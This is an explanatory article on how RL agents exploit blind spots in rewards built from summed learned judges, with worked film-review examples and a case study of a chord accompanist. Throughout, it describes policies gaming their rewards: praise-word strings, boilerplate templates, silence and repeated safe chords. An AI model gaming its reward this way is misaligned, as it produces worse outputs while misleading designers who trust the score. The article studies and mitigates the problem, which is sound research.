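# Rewards built as weighted sums of learned judges, and how agents exploit their blind spots

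## Learned judges and rewards made by adding their scores

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A video game has a built-in score, but most things people want from software don't. Nobody has a formula for a good tune or a helpful answer, so designers train other models to grade the outputs. When one model's grade misses part of what they want, they use several models and add the grades. Every trained model makes some mistakes, and an agent trained long enough on the summed grades tends to produce outputs that the models grade wrongly.

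Suppose a designer wants a program to write film reviews that praise the film and read as if a person had written them. One trained model estimates the probability that a review is positive, another estimates the probability that a person wrote it, and the program's reward is the sum of the two. Each model is a *learned judge*, meaning any trained model whose score serves as reward. The program's rule for choosing what to write is its *policy*. The designer's *true objective* is an enthusiastic review that a reader would take for a person's, but training uses only the sum of the judges' scores.

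The example is invented, but researchers have built half of it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used its score as the reward for a language model that continued passages from books.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy generates a batch of reviews, the judges score them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make reviews with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. Suppose four reviews of one film score 1.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.8, for an average of 1.2. The algorithm raises the probability of the first review in proportion to its lead of 0.5, leaves the second alone and lowers the probability of the other two. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used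 algorithm for language models, does roughly this, but also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. The slightly changed policy then writes the next batch. Ziegler's team sampled two million continuations in a typical run.

Training reinforces a review according to its score, regardless of why it scored well. If one review earns 1.7 by being warm and observant and another earns 1.7 because the judge overrates the word "masterpiece", training reinforces both equally.

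### How designers train the judges

To build a *classifier*, someone collects examples such as reviews, labels each one positive or negative, and trains a model to predict the label. The model then gives any new review a probability $c$ of being positive. Designers can use that probability as the reward, or its logarithm, or the log odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, as Shurui Liu explains in the course notes *Reward Learning*. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a review at 0.99 has almost nothing left to gain, but log odds have no upper limit. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises them from 4.6 to 6.9, as large a gain as going from 0.5 to 0.91. Training against log odds therefore pushes towards the 0.999 review, even though no reader could tell it from the 0.99 one. Ziegler and colleagues used log odds.

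Many qualities resist labels of this kind. People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, and much easier to pick the better of two things. A *reward model* learns from such choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. The reward model gives each item a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

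$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over those choices. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, so both Christiano's team and Ziegler's shifted and rescaled their scores to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training on them.

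Designers train judges because agents produce far more outputs than people can compare. For the task of writing happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 human comparisons, against two million sampled continuations. That is one comparison for every 400 continuations, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. The human choices are also noisy. When the researchers picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

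For "written by a person" no labelling is necessary. A *discriminator* trains on two piles of text, reference data (here, reviews by people) and the agent's own outputs, and its score estimates which pile a review came from. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which pit an image generator against a model that learns to spot its fakes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, carried it over to agents. Their algorithm runs the current policy and records its behaviour, updates the discriminator to separate those records from an expert's, then updates the policy to look more expert-like by the new discriminator's score, and repeats. With the discriminator as the only guide, their agents almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated robots. (Ho and Ermon's discriminator gives high values to the agent's behaviour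 and treats them as a cost. Flipping it gives a reward that is high for resemblance.)

A discriminator is an odd sort of judge, because its standard depends on the agent. In the flipped form, the ideal discriminator gives an output $y$ the score

$$D(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)+p_{\text{policy}}(y)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{policy}}$ are the probabilities of $y$ in the reference data and under the current policy. If the policy matches the data perfectly, every output scores one half and there is nothing left to gain. If the policy changes and the discriminator does not, the score goes out of date. It still measures the difference between people and an agent that no longer exists. A judge that stays fixed while the agent trains against it is a *frozen judge*. Classifiers and reward models usually are frozen.

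### Adding the scores

With $k$ judges, the *summed reward* for an output $y$ is

$$R(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + \dots + w_k r_k(y),$$

where $r_i$ is the score from judge $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the designer gives it.

Designers add judges because each one alone leaves out most of the goal. A positivity score doesn't reward writing in sentences, for example, and a human-likeness score rewards a harsh review as much as a kind one because people write plenty of harsh reviews. Developers of language models want safety, coherence, brevity and correct formatting as well as accuracy. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the weighted sum as common practice for combining scores for these qualities. Designers also hope, sometimes correctly, that each judge will penalize what the others miss, so gibberish that gets past the classifier will lose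 its gains on the discriminator.

The weights in a summed reward set how much of one judge's score makes up for a loss in another's. With both weights at 1, a one-point gain from the classifier offsets a one-point loss from the discriminator, but this doesn't make the two judges equally important if they score on different scales. Suppose the classifier scores in log odds and the discriminator in probability. Raising positivity from 0.99 to 0.999 then adds 2.3 points, while going from "certainly a machine" to "certainly a person" adds only 1. Training would therefore sacrifice all human style for an improvement in positivity that nobody can see.

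*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), on training a medical language model, combines checklist items scored 0 or 1 with unbounded scores from a learned judge, and warns that the component with the larger range will outweigh smaller but critical ones. It therefore samples from the model before reinforcement learning starts, measures each component's mean and standard deviation, and uses those fixed values to rescale the components throughout training. GDPO instead rescales each score within each group of outputs before adding the scores together. With either method, if $w_1$ is twice $w_2$, a rise of one standard deviation on the first judge adds as much to the reward as a rise of two on the second.

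That helps, but the weights still may not have the effect the designer intended. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights are.

### Reward hacking

Everyone in the field has a story about a program that scored well by doing the wrong thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns from the proxy (here the summed reward), and $J_T(\pi)$ for its average under the true objective. The two are *hackable* if some pair of policies exists for which

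$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi').$$

*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. If policy $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ on the proxy but lower on the true objective, then moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is reward hacking.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but safe, because no plan that earns more leaves the owner worse off. If it covers only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when just by looking at the reward.

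Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses by probabilities, as a language model does), a proxy reward is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant, or when both rank all policies identically. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such functions are neither constant nor in full agreement, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and a policy that can move a little in every direction can make that change. For a finite set of policies, unhackable but imperfect proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The finite result is of little help for a language model, because training can adjust its probabilities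 by any amount.

Almost every reward fails the test set by Skalse and colleagues, so it is not much use for picking out the dangerous ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that initially correlate with the true reward, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. If training first improves the film reviews a good deal and then undoes half of the improvement, the second phase is reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition. It isn't under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the run ends at the proxy's maximum, because the reviews are still better than they were at the start.

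That rise and fall is common enough to have a name, *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where more reward still brings more of the true objective. The fall can be sudden. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks the true objective.

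### Why training makes rare errors common

Suppose the film-review classifier is badly wrong about one review in 10,000. Its accuracy is 99.99% on a test set of reviews like the ones it learned from, but the policy doesn't keep to reviews like those. If the classifier overrates one kind of review, that kind gets a higher reward than similar reviews, so each round of training makes it a bit more common and the next batch contains more of it to reward. A kind of output that a judge scores higher than it deserves is a *blind spot*, and the training loop is fairly efficient at finding blind spots. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the judge's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

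The usual defence is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, which is most often the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) According to Lambert, most systems that train language models on human feedback use one as of 2026. In Ziegler and colleagues' version, the reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

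$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\rho$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength. If training has made a review 1,000 times likelier than it was, the charge is $6.9\beta$.

The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the judge can score validly, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs. In Ziegler's style tasks, it also helped define the task, because the human labellers judged style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. In that role it resembles the film agent's discriminator, but it has the advantage of being calculated from exact probabilities instead of relying on another fallible judge.

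What it limits is the distance the policy moves, and the direction is still up to the reward. The best possible policy under the penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The kind of review discussed earlier makes up one in 10,000 of the reference model's outputs. If the judge scores it $10\beta$ above all other outputs, and scores those equally, the exponential multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then makes it 69% of the policy's outputs. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, $10\beta$ is one point of reward, or one standard deviation of their reward model's scores. The shift produces a KL divergence of about 5.7 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats when they trained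 a model to write happy continuations.

Actual training falls short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million samples, though longer training largely closed it. A larger $\beta$ would limit both the bad reviews and the improvements the designer wanted.

### Three causes of failure

When a summed reward goes wrong the symptom is nearly always the same, with the reward going up and the outputs getting worse. The cause can be any of these:

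1. One judge errs. The classifier might overrate any review stuffed with superlatives. The discriminator correctly marks such reviews down, but the overpayment is bigger than the fine, and the total rises.
2. All the judges err on the same output, which makes it a *shared blind spot*. Suppose both judges learned from one website, where a stray line of page text ("212 people found this helpful") got into the warmest human reviews. A policy that pastes the line in gains on both scores, and nothing in the sum pulls the other way.
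3. Every judge is right, and the sum still pays for the wrong combination. A rapturous review that reads like a machine's can outscore a warm, believable one if the weights sell human-likeness too cheaply. The cleaning robot has a version of this problem. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner and the reward pays 1 for each, the robot does better by cleaning the attic and bedroom than the kitchen alone, and the owner does worse, even though the robot's record of which rooms are clean is perfect.

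One can tell these problems apart by comparing each judge's score with a check from outside the reward, such as a person's opinion or the score of a *held-out judge*, which is used only to check the agent. If one score disagrees with the check, that judge is wrong. If all of them disagree, the judges share a blind spot. If each score is accurate for what it measures but the outputs are still bad, the fault is in the sum, and more accurate judges won't fix it.

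## A worked example with one classifier and one discriminator

The film-review agent is rewarded for writing reviews that are positive and that read like a person's work. All its scores and percentages in this section are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The example begins with judges that never err, because the best policy then has an exact formula. That formula holds only while the discriminator keeps up with the agent.

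### Perfect judges

Write $c(y)$ for the classifier's probability that review $y$ is positive and $D(y)$ for the discriminator's probability that it came from the human pile. The reward is

$$R(y) = w_1 \log c(y) + w_2 \log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}.$$

Suppose the discriminator retrains to perfection after every change in the policy $\pi$. If people write a review with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the policy writes it with probability $\pi$, that review contributes $-p_{\text{ref}}\log D - \pi\log(1-D)$ to the discriminator's training loss. The loss is lowest where $p_{\text{ref}}/D = \pi/(1-D)$, which gives the ideal discriminator from the previous section, $D = p_{\text{ref}}/(p_{\text{ref}}+\pi)$. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out this proof, which goes back to the first paper on generative adversarial networks. Dividing $D$ by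 $1-D$ cancels the denominators:

$$\log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

So the discriminator pays for reviews that people write more often than the agent does, and charges for reviews that the agent writes more often than people do. Averaged over the policy's own reviews, this term is exactly minus the KL divergence of the policy from the human data. The average reward is therefore

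$$J(\pi) = w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log c(y)] - w_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reward changes whenever the policy changes, but each training step treats the discriminator as fixed. The term this omits is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own outputs, which is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one, so the step's direction is still correct.

To find the best policy, collect everything into a single divergence:

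$$J(\pi) = w_2\log Z - w_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{opt}}), \qquad \pi_{\text{opt}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y)^{w_1/w_2}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the unique best policy. With equal weights the exponent is 1, and by Bayes' rule $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y)/Z$ is the probability of a human review given that it is positive. The agent ends up writing the positive reviews that people write, in the same proportions.

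Suppose 20% of human reviews are enthusiastic, 50% mild and 30% hostile, and the chance that a review counts as positive is 0.95, 0.50 and 0.02 respectively. The best policy depends only on the ratio of the weights. With equal weights, it writes 43% enthusiastic reviews, 56% mild ones and 1% hostile ones. If $w_1$ is five times $w_2$, it writes 91% enthusiastic reviews, 9% mild ones and almost no hostile ones.

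A close parallel in image generation is guidance, which steers a generator towards a label by adding a weighted push. A weight of 1 approximates the real data with that label, according to *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026). Weights above 1 match the label more strongly but usually reduce diversity, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) notes. The review agent likewise loses diversity when it drops most of its mild reviews.

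The same formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty, with $w_2$ as the strength of the penalty and human reviews in place of the reference model. But it holds only if the discriminator's reward is its log odds. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that this reward minimises the KL divergence from policy to data, whereas Ho and Ermon's method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL. Both methods lead the policy to match the data when the discriminator is the only judge, but they reach different compromises when a classifier's reward conflicts with the discriminator's.

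### A discriminator that stops learning

Now freeze the discriminator. Suppose that before training the agent wrote 50% enthusiastic reviews, 40% mild ones and 10% hostile ones, and that the discriminator learned to tell that mixture from the human one perfectly and then stopped. For simplicity, treat each kind as a single output. With both weights at 1, the scores are:

| Kind of review | Log of classifier score | Log odds from discriminator | Total |
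|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | −0.05 | −0.92 | −0.97 |
| Mild | −0.69 | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Hostile | −3.91 | 1.10 | −2.81 |

These totals no longer depend on what the agent does. Its average reward is a weighted average of the three totals and can't exceed the largest, so the agent does best by writing only mild reviews, which have the highest total. If some mild reviews score higher than others, it does best by writing the highest-scoring one every time.

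Both judges' scores were exactly right when the discriminator stopped learning. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that for any fixed reward on a language model's outputs, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They add that nobody would want a model that produced only that output, however good it was. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves the equivalent result for a generator trained against a fixed discriminator.

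A discriminator that kept learning would prevent this. If the agent wrote only mild reviews, their log odds would fall from 0.22 to −0.69 and their total from −0.47 to −1.39, while enthusiastic reviews, which the agent had stopped writing, would earn more. The agent can no longer gain by changing its mixture only when all three kinds of review earn the same total. This happens at 43%, 56% and 1%, where each kind earns −0.81.

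A discriminator can be kept frozen if we add a KL penalty towards $\pi_0$, the model it trained against. The discriminator's reward is then $\log(p_{\text{ref}}/\pi_0)$, and with a penalty of strength $\beta = 1$ the best policy is $\pi_0 \times p_{\text{ref}}/\pi_0$, which is the human data. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) builds a method for image generators on this identity, which is exact only at $\beta = 1$. In the film example, with the classifier left out and the penalty cut to a tenth, the best policy would write hostile reviews 99.9% of the time, because the original agent wrote them a third as often as people do.

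Beltran-Velez's team found that the image generators' outputs came closest to real images when the penalty was set to a fifth to a tenth of its theoretical strength. At a twentieth the images became less varied, and by a fortieth the model had overfitted to the discriminator. Even at a tenth, the model collapsed onto a few high-scoring regions unless the discriminator's training included an extra term that smoothed its scores.

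### Judges that err

Real judges also give some outputs the wrong score. For example, the agent might produce four different outputs when reviewing a film. The first is a good review. The second is a string of praise words ("superb wonderful masterpiece superb"). The third is a stock human sentence unrelated to the film ("We got there early and parked round the back"). The fourth is a template made of the film's title, its running time and the "212 people found this helpful" line that both judges overrate.

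Both judges are frozen, the reward simply adds the two probabilities, the discriminator's weight is 1 and the classifier's is $w$:

| Output | Classifier | Discriminator | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=1$ | Total at $w=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good review | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 5.90 |
| Praise words | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 5.99 |
| Stock sentence | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.55 |
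| Template | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 6.49 |

If we ignore the template for now, the praise string beats the good review when $0.99w + 0.05 > 0.90w + 0.50$, or when $w$ exceeds 5. The classifier overrates the string slightly, but the discriminator scores it much lower than the good review, so the string wins only when the classifier's weight is large. The stock sentence beats the good review when $0.10w + 0.95 > 0.90w + 0.50$, or when $w$ is below 0.5625. Both judges may be right about this sentence, since people do write such sentences and the classifier gives it a low score, so if it wins, the problem is the weights. When $w$ is between 0.5625 and 5, the good review beats both.

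The safe range exists because the good review does fairly well on both scores. Suppose the agent's best honest effort is instead a clumsier review scoring 0.60 and 0.40. The praise string beats it whenever $w$ exceeds 0.90, and the stock sentence beats it whenever $w$ is below 1.10. At every weight, then, at least one bad output earns more reward than the clumsy review, even though neither beats it on both scores.

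This happens because training depends only on average scores. A policy that writes praise strings 56% of the time and stock sentences 44% of the time averages 0.60 from the classifier and 0.44 from the discriminator, which matches the clumsy review on one score and beats it on the other. Engineers have long known this limit of weighted sums. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls the points that such a sum can select "supported", and the clumsy review is unsupported.

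The template is a harder case because it beats the good review on both scores, by 0.09 on the classifier and by 0.05 on the discriminator. Its lead in the total is $0.09w + 0.05$, which is positive at every weight. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates the standard theorem that, with positive weights, an option cannot win a weighted sum if another option beats it on one score and at least equals it on the rest. Here the theorem rules out the good review and leaves only the template and the stock sentence, both of which are useless. The stock sentence wins when $w$ is below 0.45, and the template wins above that.

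A KL penalty can keep the policy from favoring the template, because at $w = 1$ the template's reward is only 0.14 higher than the good review's. If the reference model writes the good review once in 10 attempts and the template once in 10,000, a $\beta$ above about 0.02 keeps the good review more common than the template.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a similar toy case with five outputs and invented scores. When the judge overrated two outputs that were rare at first, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 as optimisation got stronger, then fell to 0.40. When the judge overrated the most common output, the true reward fell from the start. A designer who watched only the early part of the first run would conclude that the reward was working.

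### Adding logarithms

A probability can't go below zero, so the discriminator can lower the praise string's reward by at most 0.5 relative to the good review. A logarithm has no lower limit. If the reward is changed to $w\log c + \log D$, the drop in $D$ from 0.50 to 0.05 lowers it by 2.3, while the rise in $c$ from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.095 before weighting. The praise string then wins only when $w$ is above 24.2, and the stock sentence only when $w$ is below 0.29, so the safe range is much wider at both ends than the earlier 0.5625 to 5. Even the clumsy review now has a safe range, from 0.48 to 4.15.

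Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At $w = 1$ the products are 0.45 for the good review, 0.05 for the praise string and 0.095 for the stock sentence. A low score from either judge makes the product small, which suits a designer who needs the output to pass both tests. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the sum of logarithms from that goal. If the two verdicts on an output are independent, the sum is the log probability that the output passes both tests, so adding the logarithms works like a logical "and".

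"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" gives an example with raw reward-model scores, which behave like log odds. One response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training does not favour the balanced response. If the logarithms of the probabilities are added instead, training multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by about 1.8. The paper also reports an experiment that trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. The transformed scores gave better results than the raw ones at every distance from the original model tested.

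The choice between a logarithm and log odds makes a surprising difference. These are the safe ranges for the good review against the praise string and the stock sentence, still without the template:

| Classifier score | Discriminator score | Safe range for $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Probability | 0.56 to 5 |
| Logarithm | Logarithm | 0.29 to 24.2 |
| Logarithm | Log odds | 1.34 to 30.9 |
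| Log odds | Log odds | 0.67 to 1.23 |

Using log odds for both judges leaves almost no safe range for $w$, because the reward rises sharply when a judge's output goes from 0.90 to 0.99. The third row is the reward derived for perfect judges, and its safe range excludes $w = 1$. Equal weights were ideal with a perfect, constantly retrained discriminator, but with a frozen one they reward remarks about parking.

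Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) describe a related transform, based on economists' models of diminishing returns, in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. It takes the logarithm of a score's excess over an acceptable level and multiplies any shortfall by a penalty factor. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, transforming only the harmlessness score. A larger model compared its responses with those of a model trained by simply adding the scores and, excluding ties, preferred the transform-trained model's responses 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

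However, logarithms magnify a judge's errors at the bottom of its scale. If the discriminator gives 0.03 where it should give 0.05, the logarithm is off by 0.51. An error of the same size near the top, 0.88 instead of 0.90, changes it by only 0.02. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a logarithmic reward with a linear one in agents whose judge trains alongside them and is unreliable early on, with negative rewards set to zero in both cases. Agents with the linear reward learned faster and performed better at the end of training on digit recognition, on counting objects with a robot and on learning distinct skills in a simulated building. With an accurate, fully trained judge for digit recognition, the two rewards did about equally well, which suggests that the linear reward's advantage came from handling noise better.

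So logarithms suit a judge whose low scores are trustworthy. None of these choices stops the template, because any scale that gives a higher number for a higher probability leaves it ahead on both judges. The product of its two probabilities, 0.54, also beats the good review's 0.45. Rewarding one score only when the agent has earned the other, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, doesn't help either, since the template earns both. No choice of weights can exclude an output that outscores the good one on both judges, though weights can exclude an output that fools only one.

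### Retraining the discriminator

To make the template score lower than the good review, the designer has to change one of the template's scores. The discriminator's score is easier to change, by retraining the discriminator on the agent's latest outputs. If the reward again adds probabilities with $w = 1$, the good review totals 1.40 and the template gets 0.99 from the classifier. The template therefore loses once its discriminator score falls below 0.41, provided the good review's stays at 0.50.

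By the formula for $D$, an ideal discriminator's score for the template drops below 0.41 as soon as the agent writes it 1.44 times as often as people do. If one human review in 1,000 looked like the template and the agent wrote it half the time, the score would be 0.002. A real discriminator needs enough examples, and enough training between the agent's updates, to learn this difference in frequency.

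The threshold also depends on the classifier's weight $w$, because the template's discriminator score has to fall below $0.50 - 0.09w$. At $w = 5$ the threshold is 0.05, and above about $w = 5.6$ even a score of zero isn't low enough. If the weighted sum uses the logarithms of the scores instead, the threshold is $0.50 \times (0.90/0.99)^w$, which is 0.31 at $w = 5$ and stays above zero at any weight.

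The proviso about the good review matters because the discriminator could learn to give lower scores to text containing the film's title, which appears in both the good review and the template. If both scores drop by 0.20, the template is still ahead by 0.14.

Once the agent switches to the good review and repeats it, that review fills the machine pile and its score starts to drop. If it falls below 0.15 while the stock sentence keeps its 0.95, the stock sentence earns the higher reward. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes the same cycle in image generators, where the discriminator marks down whatever the generator currently favours and the generator moves on to something else. The cycle can settle into a stable mixture if the judges are perfect, but with real judges much depends on how often the discriminator retrains and how fast the agent changes between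 retrainings.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't fix the classifier's error. The template's useless line still scores 0.99 for positivity, so the agent can earn that score again by putting the line into text that the retrained discriminator hasn't learned to recognise.

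## A music accompanist that repeated safe chords

Several of the film agent's problems have turned up in a real system, a program that improvises chords while a person plays a melody. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues built the first version, ReaLchords (*Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, 2024). Four of them later concluded that this kind of training led to reward hacking, and they added a discriminator to prevent it. Wu, Brade and colleagues call the new method generative adversarial post-training, or GAPT (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, 2025).

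### The task and the harmony judges

The program divides time into sixteenth notes. At each one it starts a chord, holds the current chord or stays silent, and it must choose before it receives the melody note for that moment. It first learns to predict the chords in a dataset of popular songs. This training alone works badly in live play, because finished songs contain no mistakes to recover from. In the ReaLchords paper, Wu and colleagues found that after a poor start the model tended to continue its own chord progression regardless of the melody. The melody note belonged to the model's chord 37% of the time, compared with 71% in real songs.

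Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output, including its mistakes. The model plays chords to a melody from the dataset, still without looking ahead, and two kinds of learned judge score the whole performance.

One is a contrastive model with two encoders, networks that turn a melody and a chord sequence into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training on batches of songs adjusts the encoders so that each melody's embedding points in the same direction as the embedding of its own chords, and away from those of the other songs' chords. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

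The other judge is a classifier that takes melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they belong to the same song. It trains on true pairs and on melodies paired with chords from a different song. The researchers call it a "discriminative" model, but it isn't a discriminator, because it never trains on the agent's output. In the 2024 experiments, the contrastive model mostly improved harmony, while the classifier helped more with timing.

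GAPT uses two copies of each judge, plus two more of each that get only the rhythm, and averages the eight normalised scores. The judges are decent but far from perfect. For test-set melodies, the contrastive judge ranks the right chords first 18% of the time and in the top ten about 54%.

Training these judges requires no labeling, but it leaves gaps. Every wrong example is a competent accompaniment to some other song, so neither judge ever trains on a dull accompaniment or on a sequence that isn't valid music notation.

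The designers cover some of the gaps with hand-written penalties. GAPT penalizes invalid sequences, too much silence, stopping before the melody does, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. ReaLchords (2024) had shown why such rules were necessary. When the team removed its penalties, the share of silence in the chord part rose from 5% to 28%, compared with 3% in real songs. A silent program can't play a wrong chord, and the team attributed the silence that remained even with the penalties to a trade-off between the penalty for silence and the low reward for a bad guess.

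### The exploit

The trained policy kept repeating a few chords that fit almost anything. When the next note is unknown, a plain chord from the song's home key is likely to fit. In C major, for example, the C chord contains three of the scale's seven notes, and melodies return to those three often. Nothing in the reward encouraged variety, so the policy settled on the choices most likely to score well, much as the film agent does when its judges are frozen.

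ReaLchords showed signs of this in 2024. Wu and colleagues measured the variety of chord lengths by their entropy, which was 2.19 in real songs, 2.21 in the model before reinforcement learning, and 1.35 in ReaLchords. They suggested that the model was playing "safer" progressions. They also tried to reproduce an older method that rewards a duet partner for playing notes to which a pretrained model gives high probability, but the resulting policies only repeated one chord.

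Ten musicians compared pairs of clips from different versions and preferred ReaLchords to the model without reinforcement learning. The learned judges' scores correlated strongly with the musicians' choices. But the clips were eight seconds long, so listeners had little chance to notice an accompaniment returning to the same chords.

*ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) had six musicians improvise live with the program for 45 seconds at a time. They much preferred the versions trained by reinforcement learning to the one without, but complained that the chords reflected little of the song's structure. In the later GAPT study, one musician said of ReaLchords that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The rule against repetition doesn't prevent this, because a program that alternates between two chords never plays either five times in a row.

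The musician's comment began "harmony was fine". If so, the harmony judges scored harmony correctly, and the fault was in a sum that left out variety. This doesn't quite fit Wu and colleagues' general description of reward hacking as tricking the judge into giving bad outputs high scores.

In principle, a KL penalty should have kept the policy closer to real music. GAPT includes one, measured from a teacher model that sees the whole melody in advance, and reports that it wasn't enough. But the penalty's weight is only 0.001, so a policy could move 100 nats away from the teacher over a song and lose only 0.1 points of reward. None of the paper's experiments varies this weight, so a stronger penalty might have helped more. ReaLchords, though, weighted its KL penalty more heavily relative to its judges' scores and still lost variety.

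### Adding the discriminator

GAPT's discriminator gives the chord sequence a score $D(y)$ without seeing the melody, and its reference data are the chords of real songs. A song that shuttles between two chords is easy to spot this way, because few people write one. The reward for a chord sequence $y$ played to a melody $x$ is then

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{harmony}}(x,y) + R_{\text{rules}}(x,y) + R_{\text{adv}}(y), \qquad R_{\text{adv}}(y) = -\log\big(1-D(y)\big),$$

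with a weight of 1 on each term. The discriminator's term is worth 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9, and it falls to zero as $D$ does. It therefore works as a bonus for realism. The worst a sequence can do is earn no bonus, whereas a reward of $\log D$ would impose an unlimited fine.

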